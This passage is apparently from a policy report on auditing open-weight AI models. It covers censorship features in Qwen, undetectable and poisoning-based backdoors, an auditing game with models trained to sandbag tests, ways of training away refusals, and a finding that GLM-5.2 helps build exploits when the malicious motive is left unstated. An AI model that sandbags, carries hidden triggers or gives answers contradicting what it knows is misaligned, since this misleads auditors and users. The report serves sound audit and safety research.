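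The Qwen models often answered falsely but sometimes gave the correct facts, which suggests that they had learned the information and that later training suppressed it. Casademunt and colleagues tried to get the models to state the facts by changing the prompt, altering the activations and fine-tuning the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning and some of the prompt changes worked best, but no method eliminated the false answers. When asked to judge their own answers, the censored models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Probes achieved similar accuracy with less computation.

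These results show that a model can contain accurate information that its answers contradict, and that an auditor may need several methods to find it. They do not show how often Qwen gives false answers in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that it answered badly.

Both of these studies started from a suspicion of political censorship, but in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models to find differences that nobody had specified in advance. They ran the same text through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and collected 100 million pairs of activations. They then trained a separate network to break these activations down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. To keep differences from getting lost among the many things the models had in common, they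 reserved some of the network's features for each model alone.

One feature found only in Qwen corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened or suppressed it, Qwen's answers on sensitive topics became more or less censored. A feature found only in Llama corresponded to American exceptionalism. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no effect that they could interpret. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted material.

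This method can find behaviour that a list of test questions would miss, but it also produces false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on artificial data where they knew which concepts belonged to only one model. It found more of these concepts than earlier methods did, but generally also wrongly labelled more features as unique to one model. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a problem is worse than checking a false lead. With real models, auditors don't know in advance which concepts are unique to one model, so they have to test each promising feature by altering it and watching what the model does.

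All the studies of model internals described here used fairly small models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's largest model had about 20 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Kimi K3's total. Casademunt and colleagues studied activations only in models that fit on a single processor. On larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, they tried only their best query methods. K3's weights are public, but few outsiders can afford to study its internal activity in the same detail, so outsiders are likely to examine the strongest open models mostly through queries.

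### What the weights leave out

The weights don't contain a list of training texts. If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel, its training data probably included the novel or something that quoted it, but the passage doesn't show where the developer got the text or whether it had permission to use it. A text may also have been in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it. Testing the copyright feature in GPT-OSS can give clues about what OpenAI used, but it can't replace a list of sources.

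Researchers have learned much more when they had the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed. They call the data, code, internal test results and other records of a model's development "outside-the-box" information. In their comparison of access types, even full access to a model does not let auditors examine its data or the methods used to build it.

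The weights also reveal little about a developer's other models. Outsiders know about the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 only because DeepSeek described them, and nobody could have reliably reconstructed them from the finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies keep many versions at once, including internal research models and versions for particular customers. An audit of the best-known model can be correct and still miss a riskier one. A developer could also publish one model's weights and use a stronger model internally without telling anyone.

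The weights also don't record incidents. They may help investigators reproduce a harmful answer after someone reports it, but they can't show whether the model originally gave that answer, or how often.

### What a developer can hide in a model

The evidence so far concerns models whose developers, as far as anyone knows, did not try to deceive auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors on models that a rival team had trained to confuse them, including some that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The auditors correctly classified only one of five models when they could query them and study their internal activity, and two when they could also retrain them. This single game is too small to estimate how often audits fail, but it shows that access to the weights does not guarantee that auditors will recognise a hidden ability.

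Some hidden behaviour may be infeasible to detect. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a way to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

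Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every feasible test T gives almost the same result on both versions of a model:

Pr[T flags the backdoored model] ≈ Pr[T flags an honest model]

Such a test can't tell the two apart any better than guessing. An auditor with unlimited computing power might do better, but no real auditor has that.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in any model and hide it from auditors who can only send queries. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, a code that proves who wrote a message. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, so if the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra component, so open weights could make a real difference here.

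For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor that an auditor has no feasible way to detect, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used to start training. One type uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker chooses starting numbers that look random but have a hidden structure, then follows the normal training procedure.

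The proof holds only if certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently. To detect the backdoor in the first type of model, an auditor would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For the second type, the auditor would have to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network. The proof also doesn't cover the far more complex networks behind language models, so it doesn't show that a developer could hide a backdoor in K3 this way. But it does mean that no one can promise in general that inspecting a model's weights will reveal every backdoor.

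*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers have less power if, as is common, they plant a backdoor only by adding examples to the training data. Some of these examples contain the trigger and some don't, and they are labelled accordingly. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises it about as well. If the trigger were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training would have failed too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

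This is reassuring only if the defender already has examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know that a backdoor exists won't have any. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that there is one, and proves only that reconstruction is possible. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. A dishonest developer can do either, unlike an outsider who plants false examples on websites.

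Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process instead of searching the finished model. The developer would have to prove that it followed the agreed procedure using random numbers it did not choose. A fully open release allows a simpler check, in which outsiders retrain the model from the published data and code with their own random numbers. Few outsiders could afford to do this for a large model, and none can do it for an open-weight model released without its training data.

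### Deep access to closed models for vetted auditors

Outsiders may not need a public release to study a model's internals, because a closed developer can give selected auditors the same technical access. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in secure rooms on the developer's premises. They could also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, is a precedent for on-site work.

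Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for companies with closed frontier models. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors can examine | Length | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through queries, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
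| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All models' internals, training data and any internal process or decision | Years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4, very high | All of that, plus checks on hardware and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

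With open weights, anyone can have level 3 access to a single model today for only the cost of computing. But they get none of the records or interviews that even lower-level audits include. An auditor inside a company can check whether it ran the safety tests it described, followed its own release rules and responded properly to incidents. At level 3, the auditor can also examine models that the company uses only internally, and monitor its use of computing power for large, undisclosed training runs. An auditor at the first two levels could miss such runs, as well as deliberate fraud.

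Under the proposal, the public would get much less information than the auditor. The company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Its readers would learn what the auditor examined and concluded, and how much confidence to place in the result, but they could not repeat the tests. With an open-weight model, a sceptic can download the same weights and check a published finding. Tse and colleagues add that open release lets civil society, regulators and companies that build on a model examine it, so the public doesn't depend on one auditor's judgement.

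Outsiders with the weights can also choose their own questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own tests and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. But their proposal focuses on four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The list doesn't include political censorship. An auditor might count it as unintended behaviour, but Qwen's developers probably intended it. With the weights, Casademunt and colleagues could study it without persuading Alibaba or an auditor that it mattered.

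Outside assessment still depends largely on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies. Most evaluators had only ordinary user access and relied on the companies' goodwill for anything more, sometimes including funding. The developer could influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published. A company that fears a bad result can refuse the audit or offer only shallow access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions from unjustified refusals, but auditors can do this only once an audit is under way.

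The law could remove some of this discretion. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. But even compulsory audits would be less independent than they look if developers could choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from that arrangement, citing financial scandals such as Enron's, in which auditors depended on large clients for their income.

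Secure technical access also needs more work. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both the company's model and the evaluators' tests. By January 2026, they had used it only on small models not in commercial service.

Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open ones. The parts about records, staff and decisions could still help, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal these things. OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work for the release of its open-weight GPT-OSS models, giving them information that the weights do not contain. Jiralerspong and Bricken then used the public weights of GPT-OSS-20B to find its copyright mechanism, without needing OpenAI's permission.

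## What experiments show about safeguards that survive release

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals and switch off any filters around it. To publish weights without spreading dangerous capabilities, a developer therefore needs a defence in the weights that survives retraining. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data appears to be the most durable defence so far. But researchers have tested it only on small models, it fails when someone supplies the missing information, and it may not work for hacking capabilities.

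### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes one explanation for why refusals are fragile. On this view, safety training adds a "wrapper" that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying abilities in place. With data filtering, the developer instead removes material on a dangerous subject from the training texts before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

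In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. First, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of those terms. About 92% of documents passed this keyword search. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Running the classifier took about 0.8% of the compute used for training. For their most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every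 flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training run.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones, rather than on real weapons knowledge. Such tests are easy to game. On this one, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To address this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

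Next, they trained the models further on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Adding false biology to the training data didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

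O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good training text to be the harder part. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back.

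The models were also far from the frontier. By the usual formula, training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/400 of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experiment shows that filtering can work, but not how well it would work in a model like Kimi K3.

### When someone supplies the missing information

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This is a serious gap, because many models can now search the web.

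The researchers point out that a person who can search for a passage can read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but weaker for a task that requires finding and combining many sources, where a capable model would help most. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist information, and a model with knowledge of a subject may have the same advantage over one without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

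Circuit breaking partly fixed this weakness. Filtered models that also had this defence resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

### Finer filters and suppression during training

Removing whole documents from training data also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with only a seven-thousandth of the compute. Matching the largest document-filtered model took about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering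 became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models. The researchers could also train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, although the models had learned little medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

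| Defence | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made catching up 20 times harder than filtering alone did, compared with three times in the smallest model. It hardly affected performance on general text, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than under document filtering alone.

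The protection was slight in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 20 books of text, or 0.01% of the model's training data. Filtering alone failed after about one book. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi scored how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can probably improve at this by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to factual questions. Regulators can't infer from either result how long a filter would hold in a frontier model.

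Several problems with filtering training data get harder with scale. Casper and colleagues note that training text comes in many languages and that it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering. A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that a filter correctly left in. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and then have to start again.

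*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method intended to spare developers from having to find every dangerous document. The method confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters, which the developer can then remove. Related methods have worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. Tse and colleagues mention this approach as a way to withhold selected abilities from an open release, but researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

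### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can use tamper-resistant training to try to protect a finished model, whereas filtering the training data would require starting over. In one common approach, the developer simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that the attempts fail.

Early papers on these defences often reported that they survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

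One reason for the discrepancy is that developers usually chose the attacks and measures of success used to test their own defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with a common test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which already had published defences, and searched for the most effective settings each time. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies with every request but gives incoherent answers poses little threat.

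Every model failed, with a worst score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model helps with harmful requests. TAR, a prominent defence from 2024, lowered one Llama model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also cut the model's general ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had tampered with it, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

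Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One defence, after tuning, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples, even if it can't stop a determined attacker.

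These tests concern refusals, so they don't show whether filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* remained the main evidence for filtering until October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested its models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

### Why counting training steps can mislead

Different sets of weights can give a model identical answers, much as 1/2 and 50/100 are the same number, but further training can proceed at different speeds depending on the set. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers. In short training runs, the strongly filtered model then learned the test material about as well as the original unfiltered one, reaching 69.3% accuracy against 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

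Their mathematical argument is more general. Suppose a developer promises that an attacker will need at least B training steps, and bases that promise only on how little information the weights contain about the removed subject. Every equivalent set of weights contains the same amount of information, so the promise has to hold for all of them:

B ≤ τ(θ′) for every θ′ equivalent to θ

Here θ is the released weights, θ′ is any set of weights that gives the same answers as θ, and τ(θ′) is the number of steps an attacker needs when starting from θ′. The safeguard can guarantee no more steps than the θ′ with the smallest τ(θ′) requires, and an attacker may be able to start from those weights. Rosati and colleagues construct an artificial model that contains no information about the target and still recovers it in a single step.

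They conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the researchers happened to write the weights. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their training runs lasted 293 steps, not 10,000, and they repeated each only three times, with results that varied by several percentage points. The results also don't suggest that the filtered model already contained the missing biology knowledge. An attacker would still have to find the material and train the model on it.

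The finding is a bigger problem for any rule that would require a model to withstand a set number of training steps, because a developer could pass such a test by rewriting the weights to slow down learning, without removing any knowledge. An attacker could then reverse the change.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of GPT-OSS

If no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can instead estimate how dangerous the model would be without any. OpenAI did this before it published GPT-OSS in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how capable a skilled adversary could make the larger GPT-OSS model in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's own researchers played the adversary, assuming technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

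They compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3 to assess its absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology is the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared the modified model with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to assess the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to the risk from models people could already download.

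| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; similar on average in tests with the non-profit SecureBio | Worse on every test that told the models apart |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

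The researchers did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how much GPT-OSS added. But they had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real adversary might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, the study tested a modified version of the model, which is the form that matters for an open release.

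Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Each release can add a little risk to the one before it, until open models reach a dangerous level without any single release making a large difference. Their conclusion also applies only to GPT-OSS and the baselines of August 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so a developer who repeated the study today would compare its model with much stronger ones.

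The study also found a case where filtering seemed to have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology-related datasets used to train GPT-OSS, yet the model did about as well on biology as expected for its general ability, based on a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Halving the text on a subject may not be enough. Casper and colleagues infer that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it, but they can't make precise comparisons between developers' methods, since model cards often omit how much data the developers removed.

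### Filtering and cyber skills

Filtering works better for some subjects than others. For example, it has done little to make models resist producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that don't depend on specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

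Hacking depends partly on facts, such as the details of a known flaw in a particular program. Much of the rest is skill in reading code, using tools and persisting with a long task. A model also needs these skills for ordinary programming, so nobody could filter them all out and still have a useful coding model.

The GPT-OSS study supports this view. Neither GPT-OSS nor o3 completed an attack in any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the causes of GPT-OSS's failures in the cybersecurity tests had nothing to do with security. The model managed its time badly, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A better general-purpose agent could overcome these weaknesses without training on more material about hacking.

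*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. In biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's ordinary abilities during this training. In cybersecurity, harmless knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model would tend to refuse legitimate questions without additional text from the field, so the researchers had to add 4,173 cybersecurity documents.

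Even an effective filter would hinder defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for deliberately building offensive ability so that defenders can find flaws first. Tse and colleagues list being able to run vulnerability research on one's own machines as a benefit of open weights. A developer who filtered out these skills would deny them to its own users, while attackers could switch to another open-weight model.

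None of the filtering experiments described here tested hacking. Casper and colleagues list filtering as an open question for abilities closely intertwined with beneficial ones, and they give cybersecurity as their example. For now, a law that relied on filtering to contain cyber capabilities would have no direct evidence to support it.

### Disclosing a safeguard without weakening it

A full account of a developer's filter would serve the goals of transparency laws, but parts of it could help someone undo the filter. How much they would help depends on what the developer publishes.

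| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text removed, cost, estimated error rates | Whether the developer made a serious effort | Almost nothing |
| The text that remained | What the model learned from | Little, if the filter worked |
| The keyword list and classifier | Mistakes, gaps and political bias | A tool for finding the removed material elsewhere |
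| The removed documents | Every decision the filter made | A ready-made collection for retraining the model |

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, filtering code and training text, but withheld the removed documents out of caution, consistent with their view that good training text is what an attacker would find hardest to get. Withholding the documents offers limited protection because the original collection of web text is also public, and anyone with enough computing power could run the published filter on it to recover much of the removed text. That hardly matters for the harmless stand-in material in *Deep Ignorance*, but a developer filtering real weapons knowledge would have to keep either the filter or the original collection private.

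This is a particular problem for fully open models such as Apertus. If a developer names all its sources and publishes the filtered text, anyone can compare the two to see what was removed. An open-weight developer that withholds its training data can hide the filter more easily, but then outsiders have to trust that the filter exists.

As a compromise, developers could publish the figures in the first row of the table and show the rest confidentially to a regulator or auditor. They do not yet consistently publish even the first-row figures. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In the longer term, cryptographic "proofs of training" might let a developer prove that it had excluded certain data without revealing the data. According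 to Casper and colleagues, these proofs currently require far too much computation for training runs with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data.

Disclosing filters could also help outsiders detect and prove censorship. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the techniques that remove hazardous biology can also remove historical events or political views. Researchers could expose the censorship in Alibaba's Qwen models because the models still contained facts that they left out of their answers. If Alibaba had filtered those facts out before training, nobody could have recovered them from the weights. Outsiders could have found that the models lacked the facts, but they would have needed the training data or the filter to show that someone had removed them.

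Tamper-resistant training conflicts less with transparency, since attackers can study the defence in the weights anyway. Publishing the method lets independent researchers test whether it works. Hossain and colleagues did this for methods that proved much weaker than their inventors' tests had suggested.

Worst-case studies can be mostly public too. Wallace and colleagues described their approach in general terms and published the results, but not the weights of the modified models. They judged that the benefits of openness about the process outweighed the help it might give an adversary. Publishing a result might attract attackers by revealing how dangerous a modified model could become. But if the result is alarming enough for that to matter, it is better to withhold the original model's weights rather than the result.

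Few developers have had to make this choice, because few have reported any such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only the GPT-OSS documentation reported tests of what the model could do after tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it, but a regulator can't tell from the documents whether that happened.

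## What tests of released models show about dangerous capabilities

Few developers of open-weight models report what attackers could do with their models, but government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested how well such models can hack. By mid-2026, the strongest open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier, and they seldom refused to help with an attack. There is much less evidence on biology. Researchers have documented real attacks that used AI from open-weight developers, but none that clearly depended on downloaded weights.

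### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They were released four to seven months after closed models with similar results. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

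AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

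The other kind was the "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack on its own. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must work through a 32-step attack. The steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying out data, according to TechInformed. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens.

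| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full run on the network | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of the same run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | About $85 |

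V4-Pro's result on the simulated network falls outside the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, gives evidence for the second explanation. GLM-5.2 matched the technical depth of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to build on it.

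The open models' low cost partly makes up for their lower ability. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro, though repeated runs don't help with a step that a model can never complete. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' list prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

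AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. But its test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The lag it measured may also not hold for newer models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI did not know whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

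### GLM-5.2's abilities and refusals

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, four months older, which agrees with AISI's short tasks. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, six months older. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models varied greatly by subject:

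| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 83.0% | 79.0% |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

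An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to crash it or take control of it. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview at building exploits but almost the same in mathematics, partly because the mathematics test has become too easy to separate strong models. A regulator who judged GLM-5.2 by its mathematics score would think it was at the frontier.

CAISI's tests also provided a check on the developer, Z.AI, which had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private test that could not have been in the training data, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.AI had published no results for hacking or for the strength of the model's safeguards.

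GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was phrased. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added a "jailbreak", wording meant to get past a model's refusals. But when CAISI had it build exploits step by step as an agent, without a stated malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. An attacker who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without modifying the model.

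The safety non-profit SaferAI had a similar experience, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The comparison is good evidence of how the two models treat an ordinary user, but it understates the risk from both, because a skilled attacker can remove GLM-5.2's remaining refusals and jailbreaks can work on closed models too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the developers can still patch these.

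CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. Neither result shows whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other subjects, so the four-to-seven-month lag should not be applied to biology.

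### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their first results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August, describes K3 as the best open-weight model they had tested but well behind the leading American models.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The test covers 41 software flaws and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code on the target ("arbitrary code execution"). K3 did not reach that last stage for any of the flaws, while the strongest models reached it for 20 on average. The total score alone does not show this difference, which matters most to an attacker.

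K3 did better on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate the gap between K3 and the American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

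One success in ten attempts shows that an open-weight model can break into a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access and told it to attack. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

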